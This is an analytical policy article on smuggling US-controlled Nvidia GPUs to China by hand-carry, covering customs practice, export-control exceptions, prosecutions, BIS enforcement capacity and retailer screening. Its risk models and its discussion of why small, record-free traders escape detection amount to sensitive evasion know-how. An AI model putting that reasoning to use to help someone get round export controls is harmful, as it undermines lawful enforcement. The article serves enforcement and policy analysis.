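Security staff at American airports screen departing passengers for weapons and explosives, but customs officers don't routinely inspect them. Officers may search outbound bags, but they mainly look for cash and guns. Other countries often have no rule of their own to enforce. Trade lawyers told The Wall Street Journal that a courier who took restricted Nvidia chips out of Singapore in 2023 had broken no Singaporean law.

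Officers on the entry side look for unpaid tax and for goods brought in to sell. Since 2024, mainland residents returning from Hong Kong or Macau have been able to bring in 12,000 yuan of goods for their own use tax-free. Hong Kong Customs' *Customs News* describes a July 2024 meeting at which officials from Hong Kong, Macau and the mainland discussed how to handle the higher allowance. An RTX 5090 costs several times that allowance, so a resident who brings one home should declare it. Declaring the card and paying the tax satisfies Chinese customs, but the traveller has still violated US law if the card left without a licence or exception.

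Macau is different because its officers do search people who are leaving. In April 2026 they stopped travellers who were behaving suspiciously in the departure hall of the main crossing to the mainland and found silver granules on them (Neves 2026, *Macau Customs seizes silver granules & cigars worth 1.13 million patacas*). They were enforcing Macau's External Trade Law, which requires people to declare commercial goods. Macau's customs service said in 2019 that the penalty was a fine of 5,000 to 100,000 patacas (about $620 to $12,400) and loss of the goods.

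In Macau, splitting stock into small loads is no defence. The Court of Second Instance ruled in *第420/2025號案* (2026) that a shop owner who sent goods to the mainland in batches, through other people, was running a single undeclared export business, so customs could confiscate stock not yet sent. A month later, in *第357/2025號案* (2026), the court added that the batches need not go to the same place or customer, because the test is the exporter's purpose and plan. Customs still has to connect the carriers to the shop, which is easier when the shop is in the same city and officers can raid it than when the organiser is in Arizona.

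### A traveller's own PC

US rules contain a baggage exception, BAG, for people leaving the country with their belongings. *§ 740.14 Baggage (BAG)*, in the online federal code (eCFR), requires that the goods belong to the traveller or their family, be for personal use in reasonable quantities, and not be for sale or other disposal. Anyone on a temporary trip must also bring the goods back. Travellers need to show a customs officer only firearms and ammunition before leaving. The University of Rochester's staff guide, *EAR Export License Exceptions*, gives a personal computer as an example of what BAG covers.

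The baggage exception (BAG) does not cover a PC with an RTX 5090 inside if the owner is flying to China. eCFR's *§ 740.2 Restrictions on all License Exceptions* lists the only exceptions available for chips and computers under entries 3A090 and 4A090 when they are bound for China and various other countries. In the July 2026 text, the list includes neither BAG nor the exception for low-value shipments. It does include the Notified Advanced Computing exception, but the exporter has to notify BIS in advance.

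A student at an American university who flies home to Chengdu for the summer with a desktop PC containing an RTX 5090 needs a licence or an exception, even if they never mean to sell it. Probably very few students know this. A gaming laptop is usually fine, because the laptop chip that Nvidia also calls an RTX 5090 is much weaker. Nvidia advertises 1,824 trillion operations per second for it, at 4 bits and with sparsity, which gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 3,648.

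Whether a traveller is carrying their own PC or cards meant for sale therefore affects the likely consequences, but it does not decide whether a controlled card needs permission to go to China. Criminal penalties require a wilful violation, and prosecutors would have a much better case against a courier paid per card than against a student with a computer.

American exporters usually have to file an electronic record only if one type of goods in a shipment is worth more than $2,500. An RTX 4090 bought for $2,000 is below that figure, but a courier must still file if the card needs a licence. If the exporter uses a licence exception instead, BIS's *Part 740* requires the exception's code on any filing that is due. Following these rules would leave a good record of the card, but a courier who ignored them would leave none, and nobody at the airport routinely checks for the filing.

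### The student with six chips

In the autumn of 2023, a 26-year-old Chinese student flew home from Singapore with six advanced Nvidia data-centre chips packed among his clothes and shoes. Each was about the size of a Nintendo Switch. A contact from college had asked him to take them, and they came from a Singapore broker known as "Brother Jiang". The Wall Street Journal, which interviewed the student and the broker, reports that the student aroused no suspicion at the airport.

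In the Journal's original article, the student said he received $100 for each chip on arrival, and Semafor likewise reported his pay as $600. Shilov, in *Underground network smuggles Nvidia's AI GPUs into China despite US sanctions*, misread the $100 as the value the student had declared for each chip, and wrote that customs in both countries had let it pass. The Journal mentions no declaration, so the case doesn't show how well customs officers judge the value of a chip.

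The student's case gives an idea of what a courier costs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, counts the six chips as A100s. Chinese resellers were asking about $22,500 for an A100 in 2024, so six would have sold for about $135,000, and the student's pay was less than half a percent of that. He was going home on holiday anyway, and he told the Journal he was glad to have done something for his country and would do it again. Someone who had to make a special trip, or who worried about arrest, would presumably want more.

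Besides having cards carried by hand, the broker arranged conventional deliveries and helped prepare the customs papers. He avoided big orders because they would be too conspicuous. Epoch AI estimates that the student's load had 1.9 times the computing power of a single H100. All the smuggling cases it has documented, including this one, total about 282,000 H100-equivalents.

### The seizures in Macau and Shanghai

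The two RTX 5090s that Macau customs seized in September 2026 were both Asus ROG Astrals, a high-end version. They were among goods worth about $187,000 seized in 12 cases between 11 and 17 September. *Контрабандисты везли сигареты, наушники и RTX 5090* notes that it is unclear what else was in the load with the cards, but concludes that the smugglers were after RTX 5090s in particular, since officers found no other graphics cards. Two cards are weak evidence for this, because one traveller carrying them as a favour for two friends would have left the same evidence.

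Seizures of this kind were fairly routine at the border. Between 29 August and 3 September, officers stopped 18 people with goods worth 850,000 patacas (about $106,000), according to Hoje Macau's *Contrabando* (2026). Macau Daily Times' *Customs intercept six cases of illegal trafficking* (2026) lists a January haul that included 390 cameras, 24 used electronic items and 33 kilograms of lamb. Officers most likely found the graphics cards in the same general search for undeclared goods.

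At Shanghai's Pudong airport in 2024, a passenger took 44 second-hand Radeon RX 580s through the green channel, the lane for people with nothing to declare. These are old AMD gaming cards, far too weak to fall under the US export controls. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese smuggler tried to slip 44 tattered RX 580 GPUs through customs* reports that the baggage scan showed many similar-looking items, and officers concluded that they were for resale. At perhaps $50 each, the cards were worth less in total than one RTX 5090.

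Both seizures give some idea of what officers notice, but not of how many cards get past them. The number of cards seized is the number carried multiplied by the share that officers catch, and both are unknown. Two cards seized in a week could mean that 20 were carried and one in ten was caught, or that 2,000 were carried and one in a thousand was caught. PC Gamer's *Man tries to smuggle seven-year-old AMD graphics cards through Chinese airport customs* makes the same point about the Pudong case, that the number of cards getting through is unknown.

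Customs officers can notice even a small load if they are looking for that kind of goods. In one week of March 2026, Macau customs caught 42 people leaving with 138 kilograms of suspected silver, worth about 3.01 million patacas, according to Sing Tao Headline's *澳门海关拘42人包括5港人 图偷运逾$300万银粒出境* (2026). Each person carried an average of 3.3 kilograms, worth $8,900, which is not far from the weight and price of a single large RTX 5090. Officers there had learned to look for silver, but no customs service is known to search travellers for graphics cards in the same way.

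### Value per kilogram

Couriers can carry only limited weight, so value per kilogram matters. *Macau Customs seizes 307 kg of cigars worth 4.54 million patacas* (Neves, 2026) describes a shipment that arrived as declared cargo, but parallel traders also carry cigars. *Macau Customs seizes 1.3 tonnes of frozen steak worth 200,000 patacas* (Neves, 2026) reports on a man who hired parallel traders to take meat to the mainland. DigiTimes values 596 computer processors (CPUs) seized in Hong Kong in 2024 at about $1.54 million. The lower RTX 5090 price is the US retail price in May 2026, from TweakTown's *Popular Chinese retailer JD briefly listed banned RTX 5090*, and the higher one is the Shenzhen price that November.

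| Goods | Basis | Approximate value per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen steak | 200,000 patacas for 1.3 tonnes | $19 |
| Cigars | 4.54 million patacas for 307 kg | $1,800 |
| RTX 5090 | $3,800 to $7,490, at 2 kg per card | $1,900 to $3,700 |
| Silver | 3.01 million patacas for 138 kg | $2,700 |
| High-end CPUs | $2,580 each, assuming 100 g | $26,000 |

An RTX 5090 is worth about as much as silver by weight, and at least a hundred times as much as steak. If hiring people to carry steak over the border from Macau is profitable, labour costs will not stop anyone from doing the same with graphics cards. CPUs are even better suited to this because they are worth much more by weight.

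A trader's earnings depend on the price gap, though, and in October 2026 there was none at ordinary American shop prices. In mid-November the gap on the cheapest US cards was $1,890, or a little under $1,000 per kilogram before the fare. In 2025, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #RTX 5090*, tax-free prices in Japan were low enough for foreign visitors to cover their plane tickets. Several shops in Osaka responded by refusing to sell the card to anyone planning to take it abroad.

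### Human carriers in the CSIS study

The most systematic attempt to compare hand-carrying with other smuggling methods is *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* (Harithas, 2024), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It divides chip smuggling into four stages: buying the chips, getting them past customs controls, getting them out of the port, and moving them through other countries. It identifies 11 tactics across these stages and rates how likely each is to escape detection.

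Human carriers belong to the second stage. Harithas rates their chance of escaping detection as "low", compared with "medium–high" for chips hidden in ordinary cargo and "high" for buying surplus stock from small resellers. He also considers carriers inefficient for smuggling large quantities.

The detection rating is hard to reconcile with the student's easy trip or Chow's account of cards arriving in luggage. Harithas based it on how border checks work, without counts of successful and failed trips. His example is a man caught in March 2023 at Gongbei, on the mainland side of the Macau border, with 239 CPUs strapped to his body. Officers noticed his odd walk and badly fitting clothes. This case is good evidence about people who hide things under their clothes, but a graphics card in a suitcase is an ordinary consumer product. An officer who sees one on a scanner still needs a reason to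 stop it.

Harithas's argument about scale is stronger. A thousand RTX 5090s at two kilograms each weigh two tonnes and would need about 87 suitcases at the common airline limit of 23 kilograms. Someone would have to recruit the travellers, pay them and trust them with the goods, while a freight company could move all the cards in one shipment.

His proposals mainly target freight. He wants the US government to certify chip distributors, replace paper waybills with digital ones, and require approved logistics companies to report shipments that don't arrive. A traveller carrying a second-hand card uses neither a waybill nor a logistics company, and an authorised seller may have sold the card years ago. If these measures worked, some buyers who wanted only a few cards would probably switch from freight to luggage.

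## Why small traders are less likely to be caught than large operations

Macau's seizure of two RTX 5090s does not show how risky the trade is. Judging that risk requires distinguishing between the chance that officers catch a particular trader, the chance that they catch anyone in the trade, and the share of cards that traders lose.

### A 1% risk on each trip

Suppose that customs officers stop one trip in a hundred, that each traveller carries one card, and that the trips are independent of one another. The 1% is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real rate. If p is the risk per trip, the chance of at least one seizure in n trips is

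1 − (1 − p)^n

If 100 trips each carry one card and each has an independent 1% chance of seizure, the chance of at least one seizure is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. But the expected number of cards seized is 100 × 0.01 = 1, so the trade loses only 1% of its cards on average.

If each trip carries a 1% risk of getting caught, a courier who makes a hundred trips has a 63% chance of being caught at least once. When a hundred students make one trip each, the chance that at least one of them is caught is also 63%, but each student's own risk is only 1%.

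If each trip has a 1% chance of interception, an organiser moving 100 cards loses one card on average, whether the cards travel in one container or with 100 separate carriers. Splitting the shipment makes the loss more predictable, but it raises the chance of at least one arrest from 1% to 63%. To bring that chance back to 1%, the risk per trip would have to fall to about one in 10,000. So an organiser gains from splitting only if officers are much less likely to stop a small load, if an arrested carrier cannot lead them to anyone else, or if losing a whole container would ruin the business.

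The result changes a lot if one arrest exposes the network. Suppose one organiser runs all hundred trips. When police arrest the first carrier, they find the organiser's number in the carrier's phone and shut the operation down. The table shows the average outcome for 100 planned trips.

| What an arrest leads to | Chance of at least one arrest | Cards seized | Cards never sent | Cards delivered |
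|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 63% | 1.0 | 0 | 99 |
| The end of the network, one time in ten | 63% | 0.95 | 4.8 | 94 |
| The end of the network, every time | 63% | 0.63 | 37 | 63 |

Officers seize the fewest cards in the last row but do the most damage there, so a count of seizures is a poor measure of how well enforcement works. Which row applies depends on what the carrier knows. The student who flew home from Singapore with six chips could have named the college contact who recruited him, but a gamer in Phoenix who sold a card for cash to a stranger could not name anyone.

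### The argument for small traders' safety

None of this shows that a small trader runs less risk than a large one. That takes a further argument, with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Large deals create records, such as purchase orders, forms naming the end user and bank transfers, while small deals create few.
2. Investigators build their cases from such records.
3. Enforcement budgets are limited, so agencies choose cases by size.
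4. A small trader's expected penalty is therefore low compared with the profit.

### What investigators had to work with

The Earthmade case closely fits the premises about records. A grand jury indicted Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer near Los Angeles, on 29 September 2026, and agents arrested him two days later. According to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), he used false paperwork and third countries to get servers to China. The Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* describes evidence including a purchase order for 27 servers with H100 chips at about $7.6 million, a packing list showing them going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur, and a later email in which an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China.

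The bank records were just as helpful to prosecutors. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that two Malaysia-based shipping companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. Shipping companies don't normally buy servers on that scale. The touring buyer in Arizona pays $2,000 for an RTX 4090, so he would have to make 3,800 separate purchases to spend the same $7.6 million, and only his phone would link them.

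It is less clear whether Lui's goods included gaming cards. Hardwareluxx reported that they did, and TweakTown made the same claim in a headline (Connor 2026, *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named*), but the Los Angeles Times names the A100 and H100 as examples and mentions no gaming card. Prosecutors date the shipments to 2023 and 2024, before the RTX 5090 went on sale in January 2025. According to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*, they also say the conspiracy lasted until at least mid-August, so later shipments are possible. An indictment can also list a model only as an example of controlled goods. The case is therefore weak evidence that anyone shipped RTX 5090s in bulk.

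The El Monte case did involve gaming cards. In August 2025 federal agents arrested Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, whose company, ALX Solutions, operated from El Monte, another Los Angeles suburb. Freifeld reports for Reuters that the complaint accuses them of exporting RTX 4090s and Nvidia H100s, and that ALX had bought more than 200 H100s.

In that case, investigators found records that did not match. ALX had sent more than 20 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, but the supposed recipients had paid it nothing, according to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*. Companies in Hong Kong and mainland China had paid instead, including one payment of $1 million. US officers in Singapore checked an invoice for about $28.5 million and could not verify that the goods had arrived. The Sun's *Two Chinese nationals charged for illegal Nvidia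 AI chip exports to China* adds that the buyer named on the invoice did not exist at the listed address. Agents then searched the ALX office and found messages on the pair's phones about using Malaysia to get round US law.

In the Super Micro case, the records nearly misled the inspectors. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker, including its co-founder Wally Liaw, over a Southeast Asian company's purchase of about $2.5 billion of servers. The Justice Department alleges the defendants used false documents and staged dummy servers to hide diversion to China. Super Micro's own compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025. Prosecutors allege the real equipment was already gone, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

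That December, on the eve of a Commerce Department inspection, a camera recorded the broker Willy Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. Sun later pleaded guilty to four counts, including obstruction of justice (The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant is still at large. The defendants moved the stickers because the servers had serial numbers and a stated location, and an inspector was coming, whereas nobody checks whether a gamer's old card is still in the United States.

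Not all the evidence came from paperwork. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* describes Operation Gatekeeper, a federal investigation centred on Houston in which agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta. An undercover agent also watched workers in a New Jersey warehouse replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, and the next day agents seized more than $30 million of equipment. An undercover agent can infiltrate an operation that hires warehouse staff, but not one run by a man working alone from a Toyota Prius.

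Malaysian customs relied on physical inspection. Officers found 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport in June 2026 and another 30 there on 15 October, this time declared as "electronic components". The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* reports that customs had linked at least five cases to one syndicate, with seizures worth more than 100 million ringgit in total. Inspection can also find smaller items. Officers found six boxes of drug-laced vape cartridges hidden in computer casings at the same airport in June, according to The Straits Times.

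These cases support the premise that large deals leave records, which investigators plainly used. They reveal less about how each investigation began, because prosecutors publish the evidence that proves a charge and have good reasons not to disclose an informant or a competitor's tip. After Lui's arrest, Nvidia said its work with law enforcement had led to prosecutions, but didn't describe that work. If tips start most cases, a trader's risk of being caught depends less on records than on how many people know about the business. Small traders would still be safer, because they have fewer employees and partners who might fall out with them and report them.

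### How many cases BIS can take on

In fiscal year 2026, the enforcement unit of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had $122 million and 299 positions, including 25 officials stationed overseas (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee that enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". A year earlier, the bureau's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) put the average load at 26 cases and 19 leads per agent.

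For 2027, the administration asked for $301 million and 669 positions for the unit, with 65 officials overseas, and $450 million for the bureau as a whole. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' bill summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $414.2 million for the bureau, so the senators were willing to fund most of the increase.

An agent with 45 files cannot pursue them all, and budget politics favour the cases that bring in money. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee that new agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026)). In Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, he puts the return at 3 to 10 times an agent's cost each year. The 2026 budget comes to about $408,000 per position, so by that measure each agent should bring in about $1.2 million to $4 million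 a year. A case against someone who sold one $5,000 card would probably add little to that total.

Still, the bureau also brings smaller cases. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* reports 53 administrative enforcement actions in 2025, with $108 million in civil penalties across all kinds of controlled products. Cadence Design Systems accounts for $95 million of that. The other 52 actions averaged about $250,000, which is a lot for a private trader but very little compared with the chip cases in the news.

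BIS also issued 455 warning letters that year. The totals do not separate the letters by product, so some could have gone to people who posted a single graphics card. A letter takes an agent little time and may be enough to stop an amateur who had never heard of the rule.

The bureau's end-use checks abroad are harder to apply to small traders. It completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, nearly all after shipment. For each check, an official needs to know who was supposed to receive the goods and where, and a card carried in a suitcase comes with no record of either.

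There appears to be no public US prosecution of someone who traded only a few cards. The smallest US chip prosecution to receive much press attention seems to be one in Tampa, Florida, which OODA Loop's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China* values at about $3.89 million, enough to buy more than 1,900 second-hand RTX 4090s. The nominal buyer was Janford Realtor, a property company that had never completed a property deal, and the Justice Department (2025) alleges that the defendants falsified paperwork and created fake contracts.

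### Becker's model and one graphics card

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard way of weighing a possible punishment against a likely profit in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). In his model, a person commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than what the same time and money would bring elsewhere. If Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment expressed in money, p is the chance of conviction and U is the usefulness of money to the person, then

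expected utility = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

For someone who cares only about the average result, this simplifies to Y − pf.

A card trader who gets caught also loses the card. Suppose the trader pays C for it, earns a profit G if it arrives, and pays a penalty F if officers intervene first. Exporting beats doing nothing when (1 − p)G is greater than p(C + F), which means when

p < G ÷ (G + C + F)

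The right-hand side is the break-even risk. The table shows it for the American collector's 2025 trade, with a profit of about $300 on a $2,000 RTX 4090, and for the best margin available in November 2026, $1,890 before costs on a $5,599 RTX 5090. The $10,000 penalty is a guess at the size of a small settlement, and $300,000 is the statutory maximum before adjustment for inflation.

| If caught, the trader loses | Break-even risk, RTX 4090 in 2025 | Break-even risk, RTX 5090 in November 2026 |
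|---|---|---|
| The card only | 13% | 25% |
| The card and $10,000 | 2.4% | 11% |
| The card and $300,000 | 0.1% | 0.6% |

How much risk of being caught a small trader can tolerate depends heavily on the penalty. If officials only confiscate the card, the 2025 collector can afford to lose one in eight. If they impose the maximum civil fine, the business is no longer worthwhile once the risk exceeds one in a thousand. Because the law allows such a large fine, small traders face a low expected penalty only if officials catch almost nobody or treat those they catch leniently.

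Both seem likely. Suppose traders send 10,000 cards a year to China one at a time (an invented figure). For each card to carry a one-in-a-thousand risk of the maximum fine, BIS would have to impose that fine on ten people a year for sending one card each. That is nearly a fifth of all the administrative actions it completed in 2025, and many of those people couldn't pay. If the penalties were $10,000, BIS would need about 240 cases a year, more than four times its 2025 total for all the products it controls.

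Prison matters more than fines to most people, and it's hard to value in money. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports a sentence of a year and a day, imposed in June 2026, apparently in the El Monte case. *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China* (Clough, 2026) reports that a defendant, apparently the same one, pleaded guilty in January to a conspiracy over chips worth "tens of millions of dollars". If a scheme of that size brings a year, someone trading one card with no earlier offences may reasonably expect no prison time, in which case the 20-year maximum has little effect on their decision.

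Becker also compares the gain from an offense with the gain from other uses of the same money. A collector who could make $200 by reselling the RTX 4090 in Arizona gains only an extra $100 by exporting it, which cuts the break-even risk to a third. The touring buyer said he would do better selling an RTX 5090 to another American, so at that time no penalty was needed to keep him from exporting one. Domestic prices can deter this trade as effectively as an export agency can, but that deterrent can disappear within a month.

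The model holds only if people have some idea of the risk. A person who has never heard of the licence requirement will post a card to Hong Kong whatever the fine is. Becker also discussed a common view among people with judicial experience that a higher chance of conviction deters more than a harsher sentence. If that applies to card traders, a large fine that almost nobody receives deters them even less than the table suggests.

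### The missing small cases

Public prosecutions are a poor guide to a trader's chance of getting caught, because they include only cases that investigators found, prosecutors chose to bring and officials chose to announce. No record shows how many traders escaped. If agencies prefer to prosecute large cases, the public cases would all be large even if agents found small traders just as often and sent them warning letters.

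We therefore can't infer much from the absence of small prosecutions unless we know how many small traders there are. As a statistical rule of thumb, if an event has not happened in n independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. If 10,000 people in the United States had each sold a few cards to China, no prosecutions would imply a chance of public prosecution below 0.03%. If only 50 people had, the chance could be about 6%. Nobody has a reliable count of these sellers, so either could be true.

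Large smugglers leave more evidence, but an agency still has to collect and read it, so they may also have a good chance of escaping. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that smuggling US technology to China has rarely led to penalties. It estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit in just three reported cases, compared with an annual BIS enforcement budget of $55 million at the time.

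### Careless traders and open adverts

A determined investigator could probably find some small traders without much trouble, because they post "wanted" adverts, use their own phones and talk to strangers about their customers. Gamers Nexus, which has no power to demand bank records, found an American collector through one of its viewers. An agent with a list of marketplace accounts that buy the same model every week should be able to find such traders too.

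This undermines the premise about records more than the one about budgets. Small American collectors may leave enough evidence for an investigation but be too minor to prompt one. If so, they could lose their safety fairly quickly once BIS doubles its staff or a supervisor decides to make an example of someone. A person who sells only one card would still be very hard to find.

Larger sellers also advertise openly. CNAS researchers searched three Chinese marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Card sellers who mentioned their stock claimed to have about 400 cards on average, although the researchers thought these figures unreliable. Sellers in China can advertise openly, however many cards they have, because the local police do not enforce US rules, but someone in Arizona does not have that protection.

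### Repeat trading

A small risk also grows with repetition. If the chance of getting caught is one in a thousand per card, a collector who exports 200 cards has an 18% chance of getting caught, and one who exports 600 has a 45% chance. The reward grows too, since a profit of $300 a card would come to $180,000 on 600 cards.

The possible penalty also grows, because each unlicensed export is a separate violation. Officers who catch a first-time seller can usually prove one violation, but a phone seized with the 600th card may contain messages about the other 599. The collector is also a more attractive target by then, since 600 cards at about $2,300 each bring in about $1.4 million, roughly a third of the value of the Tampa case.

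Occasional and full-time small traders face different risks. Someone who sells a card or two on the way home for the holidays is unlikely to be caught through accumulated evidence. A full-time collector starts with the same low risk on each card but gradually builds up the kind of history that investigators used against ALX Solutions. Keeping the risk low would mean stopping at some point, which is hard to do when the business is profitable.

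### Large operations that ran for years

For all the paper they created, the large operations were not quick to fall.

| Case | Alleged start | Charges or plea | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Monte | October 2022 | August 2025 | 2 years 10 months |
| Earthmade | 2023 | September 2026 | About 3 years |
| Super Micro | October 2023 | March 2026 | 2 years 5 months |
| Hsu, in Operation Gatekeeper | October 2024 | October 2025 | 1 year |

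CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* describes a similar alleged conspiracy that began in mid-2023 and sent servers to China through Thailand. The intervals probably understate how long such businesses last, because they leave out operations that are still running. Each interval also includes the time prosecutors needed to prepare charges, and agents may have been watching for months before then.

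A delay of two or three years lets a lot of hardware through. In the Super Micro case, servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 (The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*), about ten months before prosecutors announced charges. An operator who is likely to be arrested eventually can therefore still lose only a small share of the goods. In Malaysia, by contrast, customs officers seized all the servers they found but had announced no arrest of an organiser.

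Even after a guilty plea, it may be unclear how much got through. Alan Hao Hsu and his company admitted smuggling and unlawful exporting in a scheme involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempted exports, according to the Justice Department's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Covering Katy News reports that Hsu paid $53 million and that about $50 million worth reached China. Officers therefore stopped more than two-thirds of the $160 million total, but the amount that arrived is nearly equal to what Hsu paid.

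## What checks on buyers and sellers can and cannot find

Screening means checking buyers or sales for signs of an unlawful purpose before the sale goes through. A shop that identifies a smuggler and refuses the sale prevents an export that prosecutors might otherwise take three years to charge. Screening is difficult with gaming cards because nearly everyone who buys one has a lawful purpose.

### The base-rate problem

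Suppose 10,000 people buy an RTX 5090 and 100 of them intend to divert it. A check flags 80% of those 100 and 5% of everyone else. These figures are invented, and they describe a better check than any shop is likely to have. The check flags 80 diverters and misses the other 20, who get their cards. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 lawful buyers, so only about one flag in seven is right.

Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, because the result depends heavily on how common diverters are to begin with. If b is the share of buyers who intend diversion, s the share of those whom the check flags, and f the share of lawful buyers it flags by mistake, then

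share of flags that are right = sb ÷ (sb + f(1 − b))

The table keeps the same check and changes only the number of diverters.

| Diverters among 10,000 buyers | Diverters flagged | Lawful buyers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 450 | 64% |

Nobody knows which row best matches American card buyers. The last row might fit a narrower group, such as people buying their tenth card in a month.

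The harm from false alarms depends on what the shop does with flagged customers. If a cashier asks one more question, the 495 lawful customers each lose a few minutes. If the shop refuses the sale, the lawful customers go without a card, while the 80 diverters can try another shop. If it reports all 575 names to BIS, whose agents already have about 45 cases and leads each, most of the reports will waste an agent's time.

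A second check on the flagged buyers would help a lot if its errors were unrelated to the first check's. With the same error rates, it would leave 64 diverters and about 25 lawful buyers flagged, so nearly three in four of the remaining flags would be correct. But two questions about a customer's address would probably give wrong results for the same people.

### What BIS recommends to sellers

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued on 13 May, contains the US government's advice to chip sellers. It lists 11 red flags and suggests questions for sellers to ask, such as who will use the chips, where they will be installed and whether the customer plans to resell them. It also suggests a signed certification.

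BIS recommends such forms but does not require them. It says sellers "should" seek a certification and "encourages" them to consider adding its questions to their own paperwork. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Rescind And Replace* (2025) read the guidance as an attempt to get companies to voluntarily check more carefully by threatening more enforcement. The threat has some force because sellers are still liable if they knowingly supply a diverter. BIS adds that a customer's refusal to sign may be a red flag.

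BIS wrote most of its list of red flags for sales to companies, and the list is poorly suited to retail sales. One red flag is that the customer received no exports of advanced chips before October 2022, which, read literally, describes almost every gamer. Another is a home address with no other place of installation, but BIS applies it only when the quantity is too large for personal use. Someone who buys one card at a time from a different shop each week does not trigger it.

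According to Legal 500, the November 2026 rule presumes that a supplier knows it needs a licence if a foreign data centre will not or cannot provide enough information to verify compliance. This presumption does not apply to a shop selling one card to a gamer.

### The Micro Center declaration

At the end of September 2026, the American computer chain Micro Center began asking RTX 5090 buyers to sign an "Advanced Computing Product Purchaser Declaration". This became public when a customer in Tustin, California, posted about it on Reddit. He had bought a complete PC, so the form also covers cards sold inside computers.

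Buyers give their legal name, address, phone number and email, show government photo ID, and state who will use the product, where it will be installed and what it is for. Tom's Hardware's *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge* quotes the heading "NO EXPORT - NO EXCEPTIONS". The ban applies to every destination, so Micro Center would turn away someone who openly planned to take the card to Germany, even though US law allows this without a licence. According to Hardwareluxx's *Kein Export, keine Ausnahme*, buyers also confirm that they are not acting as a front for someone else, and the only stated consequence of a false answer is that the shop may refuse or reverse the sale.

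Micro Center has not explained the policy. TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026) notes that the paperwork follows the federal guidance but does not appear to be mandatory. Another Reddit user reported the same form at the chain's store in Columbus, Ohio. Someone else had filled in a longer form the summer before at another retailer, Central Computers.

The declaration is a weak screening test because everyone signs the same statement, including diverters who are willing to lie. It can stop only people who refuse to sign, admit they plan to export, or cannot supply the details. TechRadar's *Micro Center reportedly now makes you fill out a form* argues that it blocks short-term visitors because they have no US address. That seems right, but it would not block a student who lives in California and flies home to China in the summer.

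### One card a month, or one ever

Reports disagree on how many RTX 5090s Micro Center will sell to one customer. *GeForce RTX 5090 в США начали продавать по паспорту* (2026), a Russian report based on the hardware site VideoCardz, describes shop notices limiting customers to one card every 30 days, whatever the brand. Micro Center also forbids buying a card to resell it and requires online buyers to collect their orders in person with ID. But TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form* (2026) cites two Reddit users who said the chain would not sell them a second card, no matter how long ago they had bought the first.

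The notices are better evidence of Micro Center's policy than two customers' comments, though individual shops may have been stricter. A trader who wanted 200 new cards a year from the chain would need about 17 people under the monthly limit and 200 under a lifetime limit.

Neither limit mattered for long, because Micro Center marked the RTX 5090 as "Not Carried" later in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 disappears from Micro Center*. The only one left at most of the chain's shops was an Asus model in a bundle costing almost $11,000. Most people who wanted the card then had to buy from other sellers, who might not ask for a signature.

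### The signature as evidence

The declaration may be more useful after an export than before it. Hardwareluxx points out that if the card turns up in an export case, prosecutors can use the buyer's identity and written promise as evidence of a false statement. A person who has signed a form headed "NO EXPORT" will also find it harder to deny that a violation was wilful. The form can show what the buyer knew even if, as some Reddit users objected, it is not legally binding.

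However, a buyer who meant to keep the card when signing, then sold it to a stranger a year later, did not lie. TechSpot asks what happens if a later owner exports the card, or if someone steals it. In either case, investigators who follow the file will reach a person who may have done nothing wrong and may not know the next owner's name.

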